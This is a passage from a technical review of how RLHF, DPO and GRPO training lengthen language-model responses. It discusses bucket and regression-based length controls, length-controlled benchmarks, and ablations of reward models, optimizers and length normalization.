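| Ratio with stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained at equal length. According to the paper's introduction, the improvement disappears at equal length on two of the datasets. That is fair for WebGPT but too strong for RLCD, where about a quarter of the gain remained. The ratios are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because a separate table of average rewards in the same paper implies different total gains (0.70, 0.69 and 1.10), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

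On Stack, more than half of the gain remained. Singhal and colleagues think the length limit is a likely reason, since the SFT model's responses were already close to it and PPO could gain little by making them longer. They add that features other than length may matter more in answers to technical questions. The result fits the earlier head-to-head comparisons, in which the policy trained on the learned reward beat the length-only policy by the widest margin on Stack.

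The 2% ratio on WebGPT is based on responses that are not typical of either policy. The SFT model averaged 100 tokens and the PPO policy 230, so most length buckets contain responses from only one of them and provide no difference to average. The ratio therefore depends on the SFT model's longest responses and the PPO policy's shortest ones. Singhal and colleagues noticed the lack of overlap on WebGPT and Stack, so they added the runs with a stronger penalty, raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.

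On WebGPT, the extra run worked as intended, with responses averaging 120 tokens, close to the SFT model's. The NRG was 0.03 out of a total gain of 0.20. This low ratio, combined with good overlap, makes it more plausible that length also accounts for most of the gain in the standard run. It doesn't prove this, because the second policy gained only a quarter as much reward and may have stopped before it learned anything besides length. On Stack, the stronger penalty hardly changed the average length (250 tokens against 257), so the overlap must have stayed poor.

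Bucket width also affects the comparison. In a bucket from 40 to 60 tokens, the longest response can be 50% longer than the shortest, and RLCD's SFT responses averaged only 59 tokens. If the trained policy's responses tend to be near the top of each bucket, length still causes some of the measured non-length gain. Narrower buckets would reduce this error, but each would hold fewer responses.

### Estimating the effect of length by regression

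A regression doesn't need many responses of equal length, because it estimates a trend from all of them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used one to ask what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's responses with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

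$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(a_m - a_b + c_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (k_m - k_b)\,d_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $a_m$ is the model's general strength. The two responses have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference in length. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $d_x$. The coefficient $c_m$ measures how strongly the judge's preferences follow length, and Dubois and colleagues fit it separately for each model.

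They then set the length term to zero and average over instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(a_m - a_b + (k_m - k_b)\,d_x\big)\big].$$

If $c_m = 1$ and the other terms cancel, a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time. At two standard deviations, the win rate is only 72% because $\tanh$ flattens out. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

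To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, but the improvement has a p-value of 0.07, and Arena's voters may themselves favour long answers.

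Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places on the leaderboard under length control. One of them, a Mistral model tuned on preferences and sampled sixteen times per instruction, had beaten an older GPT-4 by 34.9% to 15.8%, with responses more than twice as long. After the adjustment, both scored about 30%.

The regression also has an overlap problem. If a policy always wrote 100 tokens more than the baseline, no data could separate $c_m$ from $a_m$, and the estimate at equal length would be an extrapolation. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated how large the error can be by cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters. They left unchanged only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $c_m$ reduced this to 12.2%.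 Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter responses separately, a simple form of bucketing, did far worse, with a rise of 40.8 points. Ordinary training runs don't produce responses like these, but a small and unusual group of responses at some length can distort a comparison in the same way.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models, uses a similar method called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it, and according to *RSI Arena* (2026), it has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Arena's ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' strengths determines the probability that one beats the other. Style control adds the difference in style between the two responses:

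$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(a_A - a_B + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + c_3 z_3 + c_4 z_4\big).$$

The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each $z$ is a normalized version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, where $f$ is the token count or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, this one has a single length coefficient for all models. In the 2024 data, that coefficient was 0.249 and the formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

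*Where and What to Reward?* applies both corrections to policies trained with the same PPO setup but different prompts and rewards. Style control on the Arena-Hard benchmark lowered the win rates of the runs with open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and did not change the order of the runs. The policy trained on chat prompts against a reward model fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, and the one trained on checked mathematics answers fell from 64.2% to 62.8%. The gap between these two shrank from 15.2 points to 14.2, so measured differences in length and formatting account for very little of it. This result is very different from the one on WebGPT, but it also comes from a different comparison, between two trained policies scored by a judge that took no part in training. The paper gives no style-controlled score for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the policies' gain over that model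 would remain after the correction.

The same paper's AlpacaEval results show how uncertain the size of a length correction can be. The chat-prompt policy had a raw win rate of 68.8%, and a policy trained on half mathematics and half chat prompts had 68.1%. Length control reduced the first to 61.2% and the second to 54.0%, although the second wrote shorter responses. This can happen because each policy has its own length coefficient. For the chat-prompt policy, length control deducted 13.3 points after ten passes through the training prompts and 7.6 points after fifteen. Swings of this size could erase a length-controlled lead of five points, but not one of thirty.

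Reinforcement learning papers now commonly use length-controlled scores as a check. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compares methods for limiting response length on Qwen3-4B, using the length control built into Arena-Hard-v2. After the adjustment, its own method still scored higher than two competing methods and close to a run that rewarded only quality.

### Length as a result of training

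Training changes response lengths, and it may change them differently for different prompts, so two responses of 100 tokens may have little in common besides their length. Buckets and regressions don't account for this, because both treat length as a fixed property of the responses, like the language of the prompt.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of quick questions and questions that call for an explanation. The SFT model writes 50 tokens for a quick question and 100 for an explanation, while the trained policy writes 100 and 200. The SFT model earns a reward of 0 on quick questions and 1 on explanations, and training raises both by 0.5. Both policies have responses only at 100 tokens, so the comparison is between the SFT model's explanations, which earn 1, and the trained policy's quick answers, which earn 0.5. The within-bucket gain is −0.5, although the policy improved by 0.5 on every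 question. If the SFT model had earned 1 on quick questions and 0 on explanations, the within-bucket gain would have been +1.5.

Comparing responses of equal length to the same prompt would remove this error, but it would require many samples per prompt. AlpacaEval's difficulty term removes part of it. Other factors that affect both a response's length and its score can still bias the comparison. Dubois and colleagues describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the judge's preference partly through length, and they aim to estimate the rest of the effect. This works only if the regression includes every common cause of length and preference. LMSYS's own regression, for example, leaves out step-by-step reasoning, which LMSYS notes can make an answer both longer and better.

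In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) fine-tuned a model to write short conversational Korean, which cut the median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152. On questions about investments, the new model gave required warnings, such as that the customer may lose the principal, about 22 percentage points less often. Han suspected that the responses had become too short to include them. A regression with the logarithm of length as a covariate seemed to confirm this but overcorrected, changing the sign of the fine-tuning's estimated effect. Han discarded the regression because length was a result of the training.

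A second experiment in the same paper shows how comparing unlike groups can mislead even when every count is right. Later safety training taught the model to abstain on ambiguous questions about social groups. The number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535, and only 11 of those 535 were on questions where the model had previously abstained. But training removed a larger share of the other answers, so stereotyped answers rose from 86% to 93% of the questions the model still answered, which made it look more prejudiced. Comparing responses within length buckets has the same problem, because training determines which responses end up in each bucket.

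Equal-length comparisons can also remove real gains. If a policy learns to mention an important exception that the SFT model leaves out, its responses will be longer and better for the same reason, and the bucket method counts the improvement as an effect of length. The second sum in the decomposition is therefore the gain associated with longer responses, including any gain from useful content in the extra words.

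*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows this with graded answers. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. The paper's explanation is that covering more of the grading criteria makes an answer both longer and better, while a wordy style doesn't raise its score. A length correction based on the pattern within questions would therefore lower the wordier family's scores, even though its wordiness hadn't raised them.

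The ambiguity is harder to resolve with human votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used about 127,000 votes to adjust the rankings of a French government arena for formatting, length and language. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. It also lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from 0.717 to 0.635 for the 38 models that appear in both. One might expect the correlation to rise if the adjustment had removed only bias. But the samples are small and the benchmarks measure something other than what voters want, so the drop doesn't show that the raw ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, which also makes sense for reports of trained policies.

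Their data also cast doubt on using the same length coefficient for answers of every length. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. A single coefficient would correct too little for a policy whose answers grew from short to medium, and too much for one whose answers were already long.

### Setting the length in advance

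The remaining method is to set the response length before the policies write anything. Every policy then answers the same prompts at each length, so the comparison can't match one policy's answers to quick questions with another's answers to difficult ones.

The simplest way to compare policies at equal length is to set a common token limit. It is also the least fair, because a limit cuts responses off without telling the policy to be brief. This hurts a policy that reasons before answering, since it loses its answer, more than one that answers in the first sentence. A limit also doesn't make lengths equal, since responses that end early stay short. The Stack comparison was partly of this kind, because the PPO policy's responses ran up against the 256-token limit.

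An experiment can avoid the cut-off by telling the policy how long its response should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no correct length until someone specifies one, and it adds a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit is the length of the shortest response from three strong models of the time, and that response also serves as the baseline. Any response over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge that doesn't see the limit chooses between the response and the baseline.

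The resulting win rate depends on both response quality and compliance with the length limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of the instructions and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it on only 10.2% and won 38.5%. Among responses within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% ($29.2/50.7$) and Llama about 43% ($38.5/89.8$), which reverses their order. But dropping the overlong responses brings back the earlier problem, because GPT-4 Turbo probably stayed within the limit on the instructions that were easy to answer briefly.

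Han avoided this by comparing responses by requested length rather than actual length. The system prompt asked for 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The token limit was high enough that no response was cut off, which would have removed warnings at the end. The style-trained model and the original model answered the same questions at each setting. The table shows the percentage-point difference in how often they included required warnings, measured by the stricter of two automatic detectors.

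| Requested length | Style-trained minus original |
|---|---|
| No request | −21.8 |
| 100 characters | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −4.4 |

Of the four differences, only those at 100 and 200 characters are within the noise. Most of the original gap disappears once both models receive the same length request, but a small part remains when there is room for the warnings. Han concludes that length is sufficient to reproduce most of the gap, but doesn't claim that it caused the original change. Han also couldn't confirm afterwards that each set of these responses came from the intended model. Further training that taught the model to include the warnings gave the opposite pattern. Length can't explain that model's gain, because it beat the original by 60 to 82 points at every requested length, and at 800 characters its median response was shorter,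 at 620 characters against 1,062.

The same design would also work for comparing a policy before and after reinforcement learning, but it has two difficulties. First, asking for a given length may change more than the length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated answers at a requested word count to separate length from quality in human judgments, and warns that the new answers may also differ in quality. Second, training without length requests may make a policy worse at following them, in which case the comparison partly measures that loss.

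The choice of length also affects the comparison. A policy that has learned to check its reasoning can't show this in 100 tokens, so it may look no better than the SFT model. At 2,000 tokens, the SFT model may run out of things to say and repeat itself, which would make the trained policy look better than it is. Han's four settings gave different gaps for the same pair of models, so a result at one length doesn't necessarily hold at others.

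## Changing one part of the RLHF pipeline at a time

Researchers can learn why responses grew longer by changing one part of a training run, but not by examining finished policies. Singhal and colleagues did this using the same datasets and SFT models as in their length-only experiment. In some runs they kept the learned reward model and changed how PPO used its scores, and in others they kept PPO and changed the reward, usually by changing the preference data. They conclude that reward models are the main source of the growth in length.

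The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training, so there is no length to compare.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| **Optimizer changed** | | | |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
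| Long outputs omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| **Reward changed** | | | |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Length-balanced preferences | failed | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairings added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

### Changes to PPO under the same reward model

The stronger KL penalty is the one from the bucket comparison, with $\beta = 0.12$. Larger values kept training from converging.

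Reward scaling subtracts a moving average $\mu$ of recent rewards and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. This looks like bookkeeping, but PPO weighs the reward against the KL penalty, and

$$\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma} - \beta\,\text{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big(R - \mu - \beta\sigma\,\text{KL}\big).$$

A scaled reward with KL coefficient $\beta$ has the same optimum as the original reward with KL coefficient $\beta\sigma$. If $\sigma$ was above 1, scaling the reward partly duplicated the test of a stronger KL penalty.

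The omission runs dropped every response more than 24 tokens above a reference length close to the SFT model's average, and replaced it with another response from the batch. On WebGPT the cut-off was 124 tokens, and the policy's responses ended at 127. They apparently grew until they reached lengths that no longer produced updates.

On WebGPT, standard PPO added 130 tokens, while the three modified versions added only 20 to 28 and kept 46% to 57% of the increase in average reward. The judges preferred the much shorter responses about as often as standard PPO's, with win rates of 49% and 48%, which are within the noise of an even split.

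The changes may have turned PPO towards features other than length. Alternatively, standard PPO may also pass through a stage with responses of about 125 tokens and a reward near −0.05, and the changes only stopped it there. Measuring response length at an intermediate checkpoint of the standard run with the same reward would show which explanation is right. Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain under all these changes, which favours the second explanation.

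The results on the other datasets are less encouraging. The stronger penalty didn't shorten responses at all on RLCD, and it had little growth to remove on Stack because the token limit had already restricted response length.

*ODIN* (2024) searched PPO's settings more widely, using one reward model and the seven-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna. A stronger KL penalty again limited length and lowered the win score. A tighter clipping range improved the score by about 2.5 points at comparable lengths. PPO can also collect a large batch of responses and update on it in several steps, so the later steps learn from responses written by a slightly outdated policy. More of this reuse made long responses more likely, although one might expect it to restrain the policy. Some of these trends became more complicated when the experimenters also capped the reward, and they gave up on finding a simple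 tuning rule.

### Replacing PPO with other optimizers

*Back to Basics* (2024) kept the reward model fixed and replaced the whole optimizer, using Llama-7B and Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO without clipping and with $\lambda = 1$ in the advantage estimate. REINFORCE treats the whole response as a single action and subtracts a moving average of past rewards. RLOO instead subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. RAFT samples several responses and fine-tunes on the best one.

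| Optimizer | Average tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 47.2 | 55.3% |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 52.8 | 58.4% |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 58.6 | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 60.6 | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 62.4 | 63.3% |

The win rates are measured against the dataset's preferred responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. Average length varies by a factor of almost four under the same reward model, so the reward model alone does not determine length. PPO, which is often blamed for long outputs, produced the shortest responses.

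However, length and win rate rise together almost perfectly down the table. The paper also finds that RLOO reached higher rewards than vanilla policy gradient, which reached higher rewards than PPO. A likely explanation is that PPO optimized this reward badly, and the better optimizers produced longer responses as they increased it further. $\lambda$ is the more likely cause of the difference between PPO and vanilla policy gradient, because clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time in these experiments. The table has no row for the SFT model, so we can't tell from it which optimizers lengthened responses and which shortened them.

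### A length penalty

The penalty in Singhal and colleagues' experiment gives each response a different reward according to its length, so it belongs on the reward side:

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{len}(o)}{N}\right)\sigma.$$

The paper sets $N$ near the SFT model's average length. The run on RLCD worked and ended at 72 tokens, between the SFT model's 59 and standard PPO's 94. The runs on WebGPT and Stack failed, which the paper interprets as a sign that PPO depends heavily on length.

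A short calculation suggests why this penalty is hard to set. Suppose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $r$ with length, and lengths have standard deviation $s$. Each additional token then goes with an average reward increase of $r\sigma/s$, and the penalty subtracts $\sigma/N$. These cancel only if $s = rN$, which on WebGPT, with $r = 0.72$ and $N = 100$, means a standard deviation of 72 tokens. If the standard deviation is smaller, longer responses still get higher penalized rewards on average, and if it is larger, shorter ones do. *ODIN* similarly objects that the relation between reward and length keeps changing during training. Its experiments used a fixed, tunable penalty per token, which helped but did less than changing the reward model.

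### Changing what the reward model learns

The longer response is preferred in 55.7% of the preference pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by grouping pairs by length difference and discarding pairs from each group until the longer response was preferred in half of them. They then trained a new reward model and ran PPO as before.

On Stack, balancing the preference data lowered the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened the average response to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and judges preferred the result to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. This is the most informative run in the set because PPO was the same, and changing the preference data made responses shorter instead of longer. Balancing also left fewer pairs to learn from, so the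 amount of data changed too, but a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain why responses became shorter than the SFT model's.

Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT it removed the reward's correlation with length, but the reward model picked the preferred response only 52.6% of the time, and PPO couldn't raise its reward. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the pairs no longer favoured length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each pair during training and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. The few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response. A small group of easy pairs may therefore teach the bias even when the dataset as a whole is balanced. Alternatively, helpful content in RLCD may resemble the content of long answers, so a reward model that learns to score such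 content highly will favour length anyway.

Two further data changes suggest that the correlation between reward and length does not alone determine how much responses grow. Adding pairs in which the less preferred response answers a different prompt lowered the correlation on RLCD from 0.67 to 0.43, but PPO's responses grew more, to 112 tokens. On WebGPT, training only on low-confidence pairs lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67, but length fell from 230 tokens to 141. The correlation doesn't measure how much reward each extra token adds, and PPO responds to that amount relative to the KL penalty.

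*ODIN* instead changed the reward model's architecture, giving it two outputs whose sum predicts the human choice. Extra loss terms increase one output's correlation with length and reduce the other's, and reinforcement learning uses only the second output. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the reward's rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The trained policies scored better than those from an ordinary reward model at similar lengths. But the paper compares the best score at each length across many runs, which doesn't measure how much the original reward model had lengthened responses.

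*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) ran PPO from the same SFT model with several reward models. The SFT model's responses averaged 2,061 (presumably characters) on AlpacaEval. A strongly length-biased reward model left the average at 2,048. Two reward models trained on pairs rewritten to separate content from length lowered it to 1,072 and 1,118, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 19% to 36% and 37%. A reimplementation of ODIN also shortened responses, to 1,026, but lowered the win rate to 12%.

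The choice of reward model made a large difference to length here, but the one biased towards length did not make responses longer. The SFT model was already verbose, so it may have had little room to increase its reward by writing more. A reward model's bias towards length is evidently not enough to predict that responses will get longer.

### A reward that favours short answers

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, which makes sense because refusals are usually short and harmless. PPO training on this reward had not lengthened responses by the time it converged. They give no length figures for the run, and mention that the outputs eventually began to look strange.

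This run kept PPO but reversed the reward's relation to length, and responses did not grow. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that PPO lengthens responses whatever the reward. The policy clearly changed during training, so the lack of growth can't be explained by a failure to learn.

PPO might still add some length of its own, which a reward for short answers might cancel. The ideal test would use a reward unrelated to length. The balanced Stack run comes close, with a correlation of −0.09 between reward and length, and its responses got 55 tokens shorter. But a correlation measured at one point in training can change as the policy changes, so this result doesn't rule out a small lengthening effect from PPO.

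### Replacing PPO with direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. DPO samples nothing from the policy during training and has no value model, advantage estimates or clipping. Responses still grew on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets: from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The growth therefore can't depend entirely on PPO's machinery.

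DPO has a length effect of its own, so when both PPO and DPO make responses longer, the preferences they share are not necessarily the cause. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 2 for a 200-token response and 0.5 for a 50-token one. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that, as a result, DPO overrates long preferred responses and underrates short ones.

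In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared the length of DPO's responses with the length of those in its training data. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dialogue dataset, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a summary dataset. DPO policies trained on these data wrote responses about twice as long on average, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer. Adding a length term to the loss brought the lengths close to the SFT model's without a statistically significant change in win rate. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) likewise found that length-normalized variants of DPO, at their best settings, wrote shorter responses than DPO itself.

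Neither PPO nor DPO consistently produces longer responses than the other. PPO's responses were longer than DPO's on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), DPO increased the SFT model's average length by 110 tokens and PPO increased it by 75. In *Back to Basics*, DPO's responses averaged 104 tokens and PPO's averaged 16.5. The choice of optimizer affects length, but the effect depends on the model, the data and the settings.

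### Verifiable rewards and reward models under one optimizer

*Where and What to Reward?* compares a learned reward with a correctness check, which none of the 2023 runs did. Two of its runs use the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order, but one rewards correct answers and the other uses scores from a Skywork reward model. Both start from Qwen3-4B-Base and use PPO with a value model, no KL penalty and equal weight for every token in a batch.

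On MATH500, every trained policy had a median response length between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the base model's 466, whichever reward it was trained with. On AlpacaEval, the policies trained with a verifier wrote responses of 434 to 440 tokens. The policy trained on mathematics prompts with the reward model wrote responses of 400 tokens, so the reward model made chat answers slightly shorter than the verifier did.

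The same swap had the opposite effect with broader questions from the web, mostly about science and engineering. With those prompts, the reward model raised the AlpacaEval median to 528 tokens, from at most 440 with a verifier. With chat prompts, the median under the reward model reached 729. Changing the prompts under the reward model therefore affected length more than changing the reward did. These are mostly single runs, so the gap of about 35 tokens on mathematics prompts may be noise, but the range from 400 to 729 is less likely to be.

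The paper's Arena-Hard figures also show that whether responses got longer can depend on the choice of average. The base model's mean response was 1,444 tokens and its median 613, because a quarter of its responses ran to the limit of 4,096. After training, the reported means ranged from 759 to 1,062 and the medians from 698 to 970, so the mean fell while the median rose. The policies seem to have learned both to end their responses before the limit and to write fuller ordinary answers. Reporting only the mean would hide the second change.

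### The large growth under GRPO

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used the same Skywork reward model in the GRPO run that doubled Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard responses to 2,343 tokens. Qwen3-4B's responses grew about as much. These runs differed from the PPO runs in many ways besides the optimizer, so GRPO may not explain the contrast.

| | *Where and What to Reward?*, chat prompts | *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* |
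|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B and 8B, already tuned for chat |
| Optimizer | PPO, one response per prompt | GRPO, eight responses per prompt |
| Prompts | 5,000 from UltraFeedback | from a set of 140,000 arena votes |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.001 |
| Reward | reward model's score | sigmoid of the score minus a reference response's score |
| Response limit in training | 3,072 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
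| Responses sampled | about 61,000 | about 410,000 |
| Mean Arena-Hard length, 4B | 1,444 → 1,062 | 1,139 → 2,374 |

The last count assumes that the GRPO batch size of 128 refers to prompts. If so, the GRPO policies learned from almost seven times as many responses. That alone could explain much of the difference if length was still rising when the shorter run ended. The comparison does show that this reward model doesn't double response length in every setup.

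The GRPO paper has a better-controlled comparison of its own. Its method, GR3, keeps the reward model and optimizer and multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|o_i|/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. This is the rescaling that kept Qwen3-8B's responses near their original length. The natural conclusion is that the reward had caused the growth.

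The small coefficient in the chat runs, $\alpha = 0.00133$, complicates that conclusion. Two equally good responses with reward 0.9, one of 1,000 tokens and the other of 2,000, would have rescaled rewards of 0.8992 and 0.8984. Few optimizers would respond to a difference of 0.0008 in an absolute reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group. In a group of just these two, the shorter response gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1. The paper also proves that when nearly every response in a group has the maximum reward, some of the longest get negative advantages however small $\alpha$ is.

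GR3's success therefore probably depends on GRPO's normalization as well as on the changed reward. When most responses to a prompt score about the same, dividing by the standard deviation of their scores could also amplify any slight preference for length in the reward model. That would help explain why responses grew so much without the correction. A run without this division would test the explanation.

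With correctness rewards, GRPO's effect on length varied even for a single model. Responses from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 shortened from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens on AIME 2024 but lengthened from 3,994 to 5,006 on the easier MATH500. Training cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, which may have discouraged the longest attempts at hard problems while letting responses to easy ones grow.

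### Whether reward models are the dominant source

By the simplest measure, Singhal and colleagues' results give their conclusion only mixed support. On WebGPT, the optimizer changes removed 78% to 85% of the growth in length, and the two successful data changes removed 68% and 70%. On RLCD, the length penalty, which changes the reward but not the reward model, shortened responses the most. Balancing the preferences shortened them exactly as much as reward scaling did, and the other two data changes left them longer than standard PPO did. Stack was the only dataset where a change to the reward model clearly had the largest effect, and the other two data changes did little there.

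Removing the growth in length is weak evidence of what caused it. A learning rate of zero would stop growth under any reward, but that wouldn't show that the learning rate had biased the policy toward long responses. A stronger KL penalty similarly limits growth by keeping the policy nearer its starting point, and it adds some pressure against length because it is summed over tokens. The case for the reward model as the cause rests on the direction in which length changed. Balancing the Stack preferences brought responses below the SFT model's length, which none of the optimizer changes did, and the harmlessness reward produced no growth under PPO.

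The conclusion is therefore reasonable about the direction in which length changed in these PPO runs. It is much weaker about the size of the change, because *Back to Basics* shows large differences between optimizers with the same reward model. It also doesn't extend to optimizers in general. Omitting long outputs was the only PPO change that altered the relative weight of long and short responses in the update, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a length effect from that source. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO lengthened responses even when they all earned the same reward of −0.5, which a preference for length in the reward can't explain.

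## Removing length normalization from GRPO

GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, which changes how much each response counts. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues argue that this division makes wrong responses longer. Their version without it, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), produced much shorter wrong responses than GRPO. But Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the two changes together than about the length divisor alone.

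### Token weights in a group of four

Suppose GRPO samples four responses to one question. Two are 100 tokens long and two are 400, and each pair has one correct and one wrong response. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. The table compares dividing by each response's own length, as GRPO does, with dividing by a constant, here the group's average length of 250 tokens. Both columns keep the division by the standard deviation, so they differ only in the length divisor.

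| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.0040 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.0040 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.0040 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.0040 |

GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so when one response is four times as long as another, each token of the shorter one gets four times the weight. Among correct responses, this favours the shorter one because its tokens are reinforced more strongly. Among wrong responses, it favours the longer one because its tokens are penalized less. Dividing by a constant instead gives tokens the same weight whatever the response's length.

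The constant does not favour long responses, even though a weight of 0.004 per token adds up to 1.6 over 400 tokens and only 0.4 over 100. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so weighting every token by 0.004 is the same as weighting the log-probability of the whole response by 0.004. In the policy gradient, that weight should depend only on the advantage. Liu and colleagues go through the derivation in an appendix and conclude that neither of GRPO's divisors belongs in the objective. Without them, the advantage equals RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a factor that the learning rate can absorb.

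### The effect on average length

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO's bias "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". The table supports the part about incorrect outputs, but it doesn't show whether average length increases, because correct responses get shorter while wrong ones get longer. Liu and colleagues don't calculate the net effect, so the working here is not theirs.

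Leave out clipping and the KL penalty, and let $p$ be the policy's accuracy on a question, which is also the baseline in a large group. The standard deviation multiplies everything for that question by the same number, so it can't change the direction of the result. GRPO's gradient is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(o)-p}{|o|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right].$$

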